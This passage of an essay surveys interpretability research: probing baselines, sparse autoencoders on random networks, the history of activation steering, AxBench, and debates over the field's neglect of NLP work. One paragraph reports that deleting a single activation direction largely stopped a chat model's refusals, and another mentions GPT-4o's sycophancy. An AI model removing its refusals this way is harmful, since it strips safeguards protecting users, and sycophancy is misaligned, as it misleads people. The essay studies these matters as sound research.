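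"Emergent World Representations", which studied a model trained to predict Othello moves, included the baseline that Zhang and Bowman had used in 2018, a probe on an untrained copy of the model. A probe with a hidden layer got about a quarter of the squares wrong on the untrained copy and fewer than 2% wrong on the trained model, so most of the information about the board came from training rather than from the probe's ability to work it out.

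"Emergent World Representations" also tested whether its Othello model used the board state that the probe read. It altered the model's activation vectors until the probe read a different board, and the model's predictions changed to moves that were legal on the new board. This worked even for boards that could not arise in a real game, so memorisation of common positions cannot explain the result.

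Linear probes did poorly at predicting the colour of discs on the Othello board, which seemed to show that the model stored the board in a complicated form. Later in 2023, Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found that the probes had been trained to predict the wrong property. The model represents whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, not whether it is black. Let $m = 1$ if the disc belongs to that player and $m = -1$ if it belongs to the opponent, and let $t = 1$ on black's turn and $t = -1$ on white's. The disc's colour is the product $m \cdot t$, which no weighted sum of $m$ and $t$ can give, so a linear probe can easily recover $m$ but not colour. This is an unusually clear example of something probing researchers had already warned about, that a probe can fail even when the information is present. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg presented the result at the 2023 BlackboxNLP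 workshop, one of the few times that mechanistic interpretability work reached probing researchers straight away.

### Sparse autoencoders on untrained models

Automated interpretability scores measure how well a language model's description of an SAE feature predicts where the feature is active. A high score shows that the description fits, but not that the model being studied learned the feature in training.

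Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia, a family of open models, using sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained separate SAEs on the layers of several versions of each model:

| Version | What is random |
|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing |
| Step 0 | All weights, as they were before training began |
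| Re-randomised | All weights, or all except the word embeddings, replaced by noise with the same mean and variance as the trained weights |
| Control | The input vector, drawn afresh every time a word occurs, with trained weights |

For each SAE, they scored 100 randomly chosen features. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control was near chance. Reconstruction measures were often similar too. The scores separated trained from random weights better in the smallest models, which fits the earlier result of Bricken and colleagues, whose scores clearly distinguished a trained one-layer model from a random one. A score that distinguishes trained from random weights in a small model may therefore fail to do so in a larger one.

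The mathematics of sparse coding helps to explain why random networks do so well. If an input vector is a sparse sum of atoms, $x = Dz$, then multiplying it by any matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z.$$

The random multiplication changes the atoms but not their activities, so an SAE could find the same features after it as before. Real layers also contain nonlinear functions, so this explanation is incomplete. In toy experiments, Heap and colleagues found some evidence that random networks preserve sparse structure in their inputs and also add to it. They leave open which effect matters more in a transformer.

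A different measure did separate the trained and random models. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activity was spread across tokens. A feature that is active only on the token "cat" has an entropy of 0 bits, while one that is equally active on eight tokens has 3 bits. In the trained model, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if features became more abstract. In the random models, entropy was generally lower and didn't rise in the same way, because their features mostly responded to one or a few tokens.

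As with Zhang and Bowman's untrained networks, a high score came largely from word identities already in the input. Heap and colleagues conclude that average interpretability scores can't show that SAEs learn something from trained models, though they don't claim that SAEs learn nothing from them. They recommend random networks as a routine baseline.

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) followed up with a wider set of tests on layer 10 of the Pythia model with 1 billion parameters. A probe on the full activation vectors, not on SAE features, reached 94% accuracy on the trained model and 84% on the random one. This shows again how much information about its input a random network passes on.

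The SAEs differed more clearly on two other tests, where those from the trained model did much better than those from the random model. Sparse probing picks the feature that best separates two groups of texts and trains a classifier on that feature alone. The second test removes a small set of features to stop a classifier for people's professions from relying on their gender. On both tests, the random model's SAEs were about as good as individual numbers in the raw activation vector, or worse. On automated interpretability, however, the trained model's SAEs scored only slightly higher than the random model's.

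The random model scored higher on one test, which removes the features for one concept and checks whether classifiers for other concepts still work. Karvonen and colleagues warn against reading much into this result, because classifiers on the random model were less accurate to begin with.

They also suggest that the scoring method may partly explain why their interpretability scores differed slightly between the models when those of Heap and colleagues did not. Their judge decided whether a passage would activate a feature, whereas Heap and colleagues mainly asked whether the right words in the passage were marked. But Heap and colleagues also tried the first method, and it gave similar scores for trained and random versions of the same 1-billion-parameter model, so the scoring method is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

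### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model intact and randomised the SAE instead. They reasoned that if a benchmark rewards an SAE for finding the model's real features, an SAE that can't learn its own features should do much worse.

The first test used artificial data made from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When all features were equally common, three of the four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features, and one of the three found only 3. The fourth, TopK, recovered 99.9% of them. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43% and the other three between 7% and 9%, nearly all of them common ones. All four explained about 71% of the variance, so good reconstruction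 did not mean that an SAE had found most of the features.

They then trained SAEs with 73,728 features on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, keeping one part of some SAEs fixed at its random starting values. The table shows how much variance one type of SAE explained and how well another type did at causal editing, such as making the model place Paris in Japan without changing the language it associates with the city.

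| SAE | Variance explained | Causal editing score |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 to 0.74 |
| Atoms stay close to random starting directions | 0.79 | Up to 0.78 |
| Atoms completely fixed | 0.58 | 0.57 to 0.62 |
| Encoder completely fixed | 0.60 | 0.63 |

Korznikov and colleagues write that their baselines "match" fully trained SAEs, which is fair for the second row but too strong for the last two. The claim also holds only in part for automated interpretability. Keeping the atoms near their starting points lowered the average score only from 0.90 to 0.88, but with a fixed encoder only about 30% of features scored above 0.7.

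The atoms in the second row are also less random than they sound. They must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting directions. Suppose that an atom starts at a random direction $r$ of length one, and that the model has a real feature $f$ of length one at right angles to it. Training can move the atom to

$$0.8\,r + 0.6\,f,$$

which also has length one, satisfies the limit exactly, and has a similarity of 0.6 with the real feature. In 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. The atom can therefore learn a great deal. The result shows that SAEs can score well without moving far from where they started, but it doesn't show that random atoms are enough.

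The sparse probing result is harder to dismiss. At one setting, an SAE with completely fixed atoms scored 0.70, the same as a fully trained one, and an SAE with a fixed encoder scored 0.65. Karvonen and colleagues had found that the best single number in the raw activation vector also scores 0.65 on this layer. A fully trained SAE therefore beats the best single raw number by only about 0.05, so the test can do little to distinguish good features from bad ones. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that size alone inflates an SAE's score, since some of its tens of thousands of features will match a concept by chance. They present their results as a criticism of the tests, not of SAEs, and propose the frozen versions as a minimum that new designs should beat.

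### Do SAE probes beat ordinary probes?

A comparison with random features shows whether an SAE has learned anything. Someone who wants to detect a concept also needs to know whether the SAE is better than an ordinary probe. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Subhash Kantamneni, Joshua Engels and colleagues trained classifiers on SAE features and compared them with standard methods such as logistic regression on the raw activations. They deliberately included conditions in which SAEs might have helped, such as scarce or mislabeled data, but found no consistent advantage.

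This baseline was already available, since logistic regression on activation vectors is the standard probe. Nanda and Max Tegmark were among the co-authors, so researchers who had helped to popularise these methods were also testing them critically. Karvonen and colleagues also acknowledge that simpler methods beat SAEs on several of their benchmark's tasks. Detecting a concept people can already label is therefore a poor reason to train an SAE. SAEs can still be useful because, unlike ordinary probes, they don't need someone to choose the concept and label examples first.

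### Where the controls came from

None of the five studies by Burns, Farquhar, Heap, Karvonen, Korznikov and their colleagues cites Hewitt and Liang. Heap and colleagues do cite Olshausen and Field and the 2021 BERT study by Yun and colleagues, so they knew the older work on sparse coding. For the idea of testing a method on a random network, they cite a 2018 paper on saliency maps by Julius Adebayo and colleagues. SAE researchers therefore took one of their most important controls from research on saliency maps, a method Olah had wanted to get away from.

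SAE researchers could therefore run the right experiment without having read the NLP papers, but they missed an explanation and some follow-up tests. A researcher who knew Zhang and Bowman's results could have predicted that features from a random model would respond to single tokens, and could have compared the models using fewer labelled examples instead of relying on final scores.

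## How much of activation steering had been done before?

By 2022 researchers had used all the basic operations of activation steering: adding vectors to a network's internal representations, calculating those vectors by subtracting one average from another, and deleting directions that represented a concept. They began with word vectors and image generators, and by 2018 they were making similar changes inside language models. The steering papers of 2023 made the technique much easier to apply to a large transformer and tried it on many more behaviours, but they were less thorough about crediting the earlier work and comparing their methods with it.

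### Three operations on a vector

Suppose that word vectors have only two numbers, and that four of them are

$$\text{he} = (3,1), \quad \text{man} = (5,3), \quad \text{she} = (1,0), \quad \text{woman} = (3,2).$$

One way to find a direction for gender is to take the difference of the class means. With the masculine words in a set $A$ and the feminine words in a set $B$, this is

$$v = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{h \in A} h \; - \; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{h \in B} h.$$

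The masculine words average $(4,2)$ and the feminine words $(2,1)$, so $v = (2,1)$.

Steering adds a multiple of this vector, giving $h + \alpha v$. With $\alpha = 1$, "she" becomes $(1,0) + (2,1) = (3,1)$, which is the vector for "he".

Amnesic probing projects the direction out, which leaves $h - \frac{h \cdot v}{v \cdot v}\, v$. For "he", $h \cdot v = 7$ and $v \cdot v = 5$, so the result is $(3,1) - 1.4\,(2,1) = (0.2, -0.4)$. "She" ends up at the same point, so the two vectors no longer differ.

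### From word analogies to smiling faces

In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues reported that arithmetic on word2vec vectors could solve analogies. Subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to "queen". In the toy space, if "king" is $(6,5)$, the result is $(6,5) - (5,3) + (3,2) = (4,4)$, which is the same as adding $v$ to "king" with strength $-1$. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace steering vectors back to this kind of analogy. They also note that researchers studying word meaning had introduced such methods before word2vec, using vectors from factorised matrices.

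Researchers working on image generators soon did the same with pictures. In a paper first released in 2015, Anders Larsen and colleagues averaged the internal vectors of face images that had an attribute, such as glasses, and subtracted the average for faces without it. Adding this difference of class means to another face's vector gave that face the attribute.

Tom White, who built a "smile vector" this way in 2016, also ran into one of the method's main problems. Removing a smile made faces look more male, because smiling and gender were correlated in the photographs. White fixed this by balancing the examples before averaging them. Anyone who builds a steering vector from two sets of texts faces the same risk, since the vector includes everything that differs on average between the sets.

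### Changing a language model's hidden states

When Giulianelli and colleagues adjusted a language model with a probe for grammatical number in 2018, they moved the hidden state a small step in the direction that would most improve the probe's answer. For a linear probe that gives the correct label a probability $p$, a little calculus shows that the step is

$$\tilde{h} = h + \eta\,(1-p)\,w,$$

where $w$ is the probe's weight vector, pointing towards the correct label, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The correction therefore adds a fixed direction, as steering does, but adjusts the strength to the error. If $p = 0.1$, the strength is $0.9\eta$. If the probe is already 99% sure of the right answer, the strength is only $0.01\eta$.

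In 2019, Anthony Bau, Yonatan Belinkov and colleagues controlled a translation system through single neurons. They looked for neurons that tracked properties such as tense, number or gender, then changed those neurons' values to alter the translation. This worked better for tense than for number or gender. Changing one neuron's value amounts to adding a vector that points along one axis.

The Plug and Play Language Model (PPLM), published in 2020, applied the gradient idea to a transformer. It uses a separate classifier for each attribute, such as positive sentiment, to adjust the model's activations as it generates text. In 2022, Nishant Subramani and colleagues showed that a frozen language model would reproduce a chosen sentence almost perfectly if they added the right vector, which they called a steering vector. They had to find each vector by gradient descent, but they could then use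 the offset between vectors for positive and negative sentences to change a review's sentiment. Their work therefore combined a pretrained language model, an added vector and a difference between two classes, which are the three main ingredients of later steering work.

Methods for deleting a direction developed alongside methods for adding one. In 2016 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues took ten pairs of words such as "she" and "he", found the main direction in which the pairs differed, and projected it out of words that ought to be gender-neutral, such as the names of occupations. Iterative nullspace projection, introduced in 2020, deletes directions repeatedly, and amnesic probing relies on it.

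### Activation addition

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Activation Addition*, replaced the search for a steering vector with a subtraction. They run the model on two short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", record the activation vectors at one layer, and use

$$v = h_+ - h_-.$$

They then add a multiple of $v$, typically between 3 and 15, at the same layer while the model responds to another prompt. The vector $v$ is the difference of class means with one example per class. Turner and colleagues say that the method needs no labelled data. Nobody has to collect a dataset, but choosing the two prompts in effect labels two examples.

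They tested it mainly on GPT-2-XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. One test used the prompt "I went up to my friend and said" and a vector for "weddings". When they added the vector at layer 6, over 90% of 200 completions contained a word related to weddings, compared with about 2% without steering. The same vector hardly affected how well the model filled in almost 30,000 general-knowledge sentences.

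There is good evidence that activation addition does more than the word-vector arithmetic of 2013. Turner and colleagues tested this with a vector for "Anger" minus "Calm", which they normally recorded after the first 20 layers had processed the two words. When they instead took the difference between the raw word embeddings and added it at the same place, the completions became barely any angrier. Most of the effect therefore came from what the layers had computed, although they judged this from sample completions.

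The first version of Turner and colleagues' paper credits much of the earlier work. It cites Mikolov, Larsen, White and PPLM, and describes Subramani and colleagues as pioneers of the approach. It leaves out Giulianelli, Bolukbasi, iterative nullspace projection and Bau's neuron study. The omission of Giulianelli affects one of the paper's arguments. Turner and colleagues present successful steering as stronger evidence that a model uses a linear feature than a probe provides. They are right, but Giulianelli and colleagues had taken the same step from reading a property to changing it five years earlier.

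The main experiments also compare the steered model only with the unsteered one. They show that activation addition works on GPT-2-XL, but not whether it works better than PPLM or Subramani's vectors. Activation addition is simpler, since it needs no training and no gradients. Turner and colleagues mention that Kenneth Li and others had independently developed a similar method that year. That method used probes to find the attention heads that best separated true from false statements, then shifted those heads' activations.

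Researchers have since come to credit the difference of means to more recent papers. Barez and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Nina Rimsky and others, while *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 paper by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark. Both citations are reasonable for language models, but a reader who followed them would not learn that the method was at least nine years old. Several of Wu's co-authors are well known in NLP, so experienced researchers overlook older sources too.

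### Representation engineering and Belinkov's complaint

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, made broader claims. They presented representation engineering as an alternative to mechanistic interpretability, one that would study whole concepts such as honesty without first explaining neurons and circuits. Their basic method, linear artificial tomography (LAT), has three steps:

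1. Give the model texts that vary in some concept, with a prompt asking how much of the concept each contains.
2. Record the activation vectors.
3. Fit a linear model, usually by finding the main direction in which pairs of vectors differ.

They used the resulting directions to monitor the model and to change its behaviour. Their subjects included honesty, power-seeking, emotion, bias and memorised text. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, their methods used no labels and raised accuracy by 18.1 percentage points over the model's ordinary answers. They also introduced ways to train a model to have different representations, which activation addition does not attempt.

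Belinkov criticised this paper for ignoring about five years of research, though he also called it important work in the post that Saphra and Wiegreffe quote. Zou and colleagues later revised the paper, so its current references don't show what the version Belinkov read had cited. The revised version cites his review of probing, work by Mikolov and Bolukbasi, and research on amnesic probing and activation addition.

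Part of the complaint still applies to the revised text. Its related work survey does not mention Giulianelli, the translation neurons, PPLM or Subramani, all of which are closer precedents for control than most of what it cites. It also says that the study of representations across populations of neurons "currently has no analogue in machine learning". Probing had been such an analogue for years, and the same paper calls linear probes a common tool a few pages later.

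The third step of LAT also resembles how Bolukbasi and colleagues found their gender direction. Both take pairs of vectors and look for the main direction in which they differ. Zou and colleagues cite Bolukbasi for finding gender bias in word vectors but don't mention this similarity. They never claim to have invented the calculation, and they describe LAT as a baseline. Belinkov's charge is therefore stronger as a complaint about missing precedents and comparisons than as a claim that they passed off old work as new.

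Some later uses of steering go well beyond the older work. Barez and colleagues describe persona vectors, a 2025 technique that finds a direction for a character trait such as sycophancy. Steering along that direction while fine-tuning a model limits how much of the trait the model acquires. Measuring training examples against the direction can also flag those likely to cause the trait. Other researchers now steer along curved paths, because some concepts don't lie along a straight line.

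### What is left after deleting a direction

Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg showed in 2019 that Bolukbasi's debiasing had hidden much of the bias without removing it. Words that had been strongly associated with one gender still clustered together after the deletion, and a classifier could still predict which gender a word had leaned towards. Four occupations in the toy space show how this can happen:

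| Word | Original vector | Overlap with $v$ | Vector after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | (5, 0) | 10 | (1, −2) |
| Carpenter | (6, −2) | 10 | (2, −4) |
| Nurse | (1, 3) | 5 | (−1, 2) |
| Receptionist | (0, 5) | 5 | (−2, 4) |

After the deletion, every word has zero overlap with $v$, as intended. But the second number is still negative for the two stereotypically male jobs and positive for the other two, so a new classifier can separate the two groups perfectly. The direction $v$ came from words like "he" and "she", but the stereotype also affected the occupations in another way.

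In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction mediates whether a chat model refuses a request. They found it by subtracting average activations for harmless requests from those for requests the model refuses, and deleting it largely stopped the refusals. This is sound evidence that refusal depends on the direction, but given Gonen and Goldberg's result, the missing refusals alone do not show that the model has stopped representing harmfulness. Barez and colleagues also warn that a steering direction found for one model or task may not work on another.

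### Activation patching and its names

Activation patching replaces activations with those from another input, so the researcher doesn't have to choose a direction. Suppose a model correctly answers $(2+3) \times 4 = 20$ and $(1+6) \times 2 = 14$, and a researcher thinks an activation vector stores the sum in brackets. Copying that vector from the second problem into the first should make the model answer $7 \times 4 = 28$. If it does so for many pairs of problems, the hypothesis has good support.

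Jesse Vig and colleagues used the technique in their 2020 study of gender bias, as part of what they called causal mediation analysis. Atticus Geiger and colleagues published it later that year under the name interchange intervention. According to Christopher Potts, who worked with Geiger, Geiger had found it independently while building on a theory of causal models by Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern. Rediscovery therefore also happened within academic NLP, but it did little harm in this case because Geiger's group knew of Vig's paper by the time they published and cited it extensively.

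The technique had gained two more names by 2023. Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced "causal tracing" in 2022 to find where a model stores facts. They disturbed the words that name the subject of a sentence, so that the model no longer produced the fact, and then restored the original activations a few at a time to see which ones brought it back. "Activation patching" seems to come from a study by Kevin Wang and colleagues of how GPT-2 identifies which person a sentence refers to. Nanda's guide credited the technique to Meng's paper, and a newcomer searching for "activation patching" could easily have missed the 2020 papers, which used different terms. Mueller and colleagues have since returned to the terms in Vig's study.

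Patching and steering are closer than their separate names suggest. In 2023 Geiger and colleagues introduced a method that learns which directions to swap, leaving the rest of the vector alone. For a single direction $v$, a base vector $b$ and a source vector $s$, the swap is

$$\tilde{b} = b + \frac{s \cdot v - b \cdot v}{v \cdot v}\, v.$$

This replaces the base's component along $v$ with the source's. With "he" as the base and "she" as the source, the overlaps are 7 and 2, so the result is $(3,1) - (2,1) = (1,0)$, which is "she". Unlike steering, which adds the same vector to every input, a swap sets each input's component along $v$ to a specific value.

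### AxBench

Geiger and Potts also worked with Wu and others on AxBench, which compared steering methods with one another and with ordinary ways of controlling a model. AxBench tested two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. The 500 concepts for each layer came from a public list of labels for SAE features. For each concept, the supervised methods trained on 72 texts that contained it, written by a language model, and 72 that did not.

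In the steering test, the model had to follow an ordinary instruction while also bringing in the concept. A language model judged whether the answer included the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent, with 0, 1 or 2 points for each. The final score is the harmonic mean,

$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f},$$

where $c$, $i$ and $f$ are the three ratings. It falls to zero if any of them is zero. For example, one steered model recommended sights in Beijing when asked about Montgomery, Alabama. It got full marks for including the concept "China" but zero for following the instruction, so its score was zero.

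Wu and colleagues also tested detection, measured by the chance that a method ranks a text with the concept above one without it. These are the average results:

| Method | Detection (0 to 1) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT, a form of finetuning | not tested | 0.741 |
| LoRA, a form of finetuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a new method from Wu and colleagues | 0.938 | 0.543 |
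| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| LAT | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting beat every representation method at steering. Its lead was much wider on the larger model, where it scored over 1.07 and ReFT-r1 scored no more than 0.63. LoReFT, which learns to edit activation vectors, scored slightly higher than prompting at one layer of the smaller model (0.701 against 0.698), but Wu and colleagues class it as finetuning.

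The difference of means did best at detection and beat SAEs at both detection and steering. Its advantage over SAEs at steering was modest, winning 58.7% of concept-by-concept comparisons, with ties counted as half a win. At detection, even a classifier that only counted words, without using the model's internals, scored 0.914. LAT did worse than the difference of means at both tasks, so Zou and colleagues' paper would probably have been better with the older method as a baseline. That comparison slightly favors the difference of means, because LAT did not use the labels.

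The probe was almost the best detector but one of the worst at steering. Neuroimaging researchers had described a likely reason in 2014, in a paper by Stefan Haufe and others that Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, cite. Suppose that a concept adds $s$ to the first number of a vector, and that unrelated activity adds $n$ to both numbers:

$$h = (s + n,\; n).$$

The direction that best detects a concept can be a poor one for producing it. A probe with weights $(1,-1)$ recovers $s$ perfectly, because $(s+n) - n = s$, but steering along $(1,-1)$ also lowers the second number, which the concept never affects. The difference of means points along $(1,0)$, which changes only the first number, because averaging over many examples cancels the unrelated activity $n$.

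Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the SAEs' poor results are partly due to poor labels. The automatic labels often described particular words and missed more abstract meanings. Steering with a mislabeled feature can score zero even when the steering works perfectly.

Jørgensen and Hansen replied by relabelling the features. They used posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions with topics such as "baseball", and matched each tag to the SAE feature whose activity best predicted it. They then kept the 50 best matches that also passed a test of how strongly the feature affects the model's output. They made several other changes:

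- They steered layers 17 and 32 of the larger Gemma model, while Wu and colleagues had used layers 20 and 31.
- Their SAEs were sparser, with about ten features active at a time.
- They fixed the chosen feature's activity at a set value $\alpha$, where Wu and colleagues had added a fixed amount.

If the feature's atom is $d$ and its normal activity is $z$, fixing the activity gives

$$\tilde{h} = h + (\alpha - z)\,d,$$

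so the push is smaller when the feature is already active. They also say that they chose the strength separately for each feature whereas AxBench used one strength for all, but Wu and colleagues describe choosing it separately for each concept.

With these changes, SAE steering scored about as well as AxBench's LoRA result on several forums. LoRA had scored about 0.6 on the larger model, compared with 0.19 and 0.14 for SAEs at the two layers Wu and colleagues tested. SAE steering therefore improved roughly three- to fourfold, but still scored below prompting. The new labels probably account for most of the gain. Randomly chosen features with their old labels scored about as poorly as before, and denser SAEs made little difference. Jørgensen and Hansen had tuned their method on one layer and seven forums, but it also worked on the other layer. They could not get it to work well on Llama 3.1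 8B.

Part of the gain may come from easier concepts, because prompting also improved with the new labels. But Jørgensen and Hansen note that SAE steering nearly caught up with prompting on the rating for including the concept. They call their paper a partial rebuttal, which is more accurate than its subtitle's claim that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines". Their method needs labelled posts, so it loses some of the SAE's main advantage over a probe. Anyone with those posts could also steer with the difference of means, which is the average activation for posts with a tag minus the average for posts without it. Jørgensen and Hansen did not test this on their own topics, so nobody knows whether their relabelled features would beat it.

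## What did neglecting earlier work cost, and what did starting afresh gain?

By neglecting earlier work, interpretability researchers duplicated some effort and delayed some important comparisons, by a little over a year in the clearest cases. The newcomers brought people and money that the older field had lacked, though they might have done so even if they had read more of its work. Some critics blame the field's culture for a rush into SAEs in 2024. Neglect of earlier work is harder to blame, because reading most of the older papers on sparse coding would have encouraged the rush.

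### Duplicated work and hidden papers

Casper's 2023 post on blind spots in safety research, and the comments under it, give some examples of duplicated work. In 2022 Anthropic researchers introduced the softmax linear unit, which makes the neurons in a layer compete so that each is easier to interpret. Casper pointed out that researchers had already used this kind of competition, called lateral inhibition, to counter entanglement, and that the 2012 image classifier AlexNet contained a form of it.

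Causal scrubbing, a 2022 method, may be another case of neglecting earlier work. It tests an explanation of a network by replacing activations that shouldn't matter if the explanation is right. Atticus Geiger, Thomas Icard and Christopher Potts had been working since 2020 on causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple program correctly describes the causes inside a network. One reader suggested this case but had not compared the two closely.

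Different terms make such overlaps hard to find. In 1989 Simon Thorpe studied how a network can represent more concepts than it has dimensions, but he called this "distributed coding", so a search for "superposition" would have missed it. Casper wrote that differences in terminology had confused and limited him, though this is one person's experience.

Some of the delays can be dated. Zou and colleagues published LAT in October 2023, and fifteen months passed before Wu and colleagues showed in AxBench that the older difference of means worked better. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues compared SAEs with ordinary probes sixteen months after Bricken and colleagues' SAE paper. The older methods were simple and needed little compute, so others could have run similar comparisons much sooner.

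### The rush into sparse autoencoders

In 2026, Potts, a Stanford researcher who helped create AxBench, described the SAE boom in the notes to a comic song about rival interpretability methods. He dates the boom from about 23 May 2024 to 26 March 2025. In those ten months, he writes, people would say "mech-interp" and mean only SAEs, and he often met junior researchers who thought no other approach was conceivable.

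The boom began with Golden Gate Claude, a version of Anthropic's chatbot that kept mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge because researchers had amplified one SAE feature. Potts objects that Anthropic did not compare this with simply prompting the model. He had already posted in August 2024 that the convergence on SAEs "seems premature".

The literature of the time partly supports him. In 2024 Saphra and Wiegreffe listed eleven follow-ups to Bricken and colleagues' paper, all published that year. They also listed five papers on circuits from the same year, but at least two of those relied on SAEs or a closely related method.

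Potts also estimates the cost of Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs. It took over 20% of the computation used to train GPT-3, or about $6.3 \times 10^{22}$ operations. A chip performing $10^{14}$ operations per second would need 175,000 hours to do this, and renting it for that long would cost $210,000 to $350,000. He argues that the same money could train a very large number of small probes. But many other researchers have since used these SAEs, including for AxBench, so the money was not simply lost. The larger cost was probably researchers' time, which nobody has estimated.

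His most serious claim is that most negative evaluations of SAEs carried little weight until influential insiders began to criticise SAEs. The timing of the boom's end fits this claim. On 26 March 2025 Nanda's team at Google DeepMind reported that ordinary linear probes detected harmful requests better than probes on SAE features, and said it would give SAE research lower priority. Outsiders had already published negative results. In September 2024 Maheep Chaudhary and Geiger found that SAEs struggled to match the raw numbers in the activation vector when the task was to change one fact about a city without changing another.

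However, AxBench and the tests on random networks by Heap and colleagues appeared only in late January 2025, two months before the DeepMind report. The DeepMind team also ran its own experiments, so its report added new evidence as well as an insider's opinion. Researchers may have been waiting for permission, or may have changed their minds as results accumulated. The dates fit both explanations, and Potts, as a creator of AxBench, has a stake in the first.

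Even if he is right, reading more of the earlier work might not have prevented the boom, because Faruqui, Subramanian, Yun and their colleagues had reported that sparse coding made language representations easier to interpret. The probing literature would have been more useful, since researchers in that field had learned to compare new methods with simple baselines.

NLP researchers who knew their own literature also rushed into fashionable methods. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe how interest in interpreting word vectors surged after word2vec and soon faded. Attention maps then became a popular way to interpret language models, until other NLP researchers identified their limitations.

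### The pragmatic turn

In December 2025 Nanda and colleagues argued that attempts to reverse engineer whole models had made too little progress, and that researchers should work on concrete safety problems and try simple methods first. They called this approach "pragmatic".

Casper had said something similar almost three years earlier. A reader had defended research on toy problems because it often leads to useful theories. Casper replied that such research should eventually lead to competitive engineering, and that he saw no clear trend in that direction after six years of work on circuits. Nanda already knew of Casper's post, which gives some further support to Potts's view that insiders decide when the field changes course. However, Nanda also had nearly three more years of results to judge by.

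Potts thinks the change was too abrupt, because the researchers had given an extremely ambitious goal only about four years when it might take 40 or even 400. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025), written for a meeting organised by Anthropic and the interpretability company Goodfire, he had conceded that interpretability had not yet come close to making AI safer. For example, when OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed the problem from its behaviour and fixed it by changing its later training and its instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody used a circuit to find or fix it. Nanda and colleagues responded to such disappointments by concentrating on safety problems, while Potts recommended that the field diversify away from safety.

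Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, a September 2026 guide by an outside commentator, similarly reports that attempts to use feature maps for practical work such as lie detection generally failed to beat simpler methods. It adds that researchers gave up hope of finding a single technique that would explain everything.

### The case for starting afresh

Casper's critics made a better case for reinvention than he had allowed for. One reader argued that groups in a healthy field often work on the same topic under different names. The reader thought this was harmful only when isolation wastes work, and that anyone who criticizes it has to show that it did. The reader also said that researchers often publish on the same concept but much more rarely do exactly the same technical work, and that starting from scratch can help a field progress. Casper replied that his complaint went beyond citations.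 He thought Olah and colleagues' 2017 and 2020 articles had started a separate line of research under new names, which caused confusion and redundant work.

Bricken and colleagues presented the trick of resetting inactive hidden units as their own discovery, although K-SVD's inventors had already recommended something very similar. Specific examples like this are needed to show that work was repeated, because papers on the same concept can differ in important ways. But some wasted effort can't be identified by comparing papers, for instance when a researcher never finds a method that would have helped.

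Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn argued that interpretability researchers are still working out their goals, so they should be free to explore without benchmarks, fixed metrics or settled conventions about what counts as a result. Fixing a metric too early is risky. If the field had agreed in 2023 to rank SAEs by automated interpretability scores, it would have chosen a measure that barely distinguishes trained models from random ones.

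Potts agrees that benchmarks can encourage people to refine old ideas instead of trying new ones, but he thinks doing without them does more to protect established groups. An unknown researcher with an odd idea can attract attention by doing well on a benchmark, whereas Anthropic's ideas get attention anyway. He compares the situation to Noam Chomsky's Minimalist Program in linguistics, which Chomsky still calls a programme more than thirty years after it began. AxBench took only a few months and very little money, so Potts thinks a large company could easily both explore freely and build benchmarks. This seems right, as long as researchers treat each benchmark as provisional and check what a random baseline scores on it.

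Saphra and Wiegreffe accuse the newcomers of rediscovering earlier work, but they also say that nobody should take for granted the energy and opportunities the newcomers brought. In 2024 they warned that safety researchers might turn away from interpretability and take some of the funding with them. Potts reports that Nanda's December 2025 post made many people he knows more sceptical of interpretability as a whole.

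The newcomers may not have needed to ignore older work to bring these benefits. Their worries about AI and the donations they attracted did not depend on what they had read. But people from outside machine learning could start a project quickly after a short tutorial, and a reading list covering five more years of NLP papers might have discouraged some of them.

Nobody can observe how mechanistic interpretability would have developed if its researchers had read more of the earlier work, so neither critics nor defenders can prove their case. No published study appears to have counted citations between the two communities. The evidence therefore consists of individual cases, most of which critics or defenders chose to support their argument.

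### The return to neurons

In late 2026 several groups went back to studying individual neurons. Much of the field had given up on them, partly because of *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026, first released in 2024), the Anthropic study behind Golden Gate Claude. For 82% of the study's SAE features, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature. *Scaling Monosemanticity* also found that 100 random features were significantly more interpretable than 100 random neurons.

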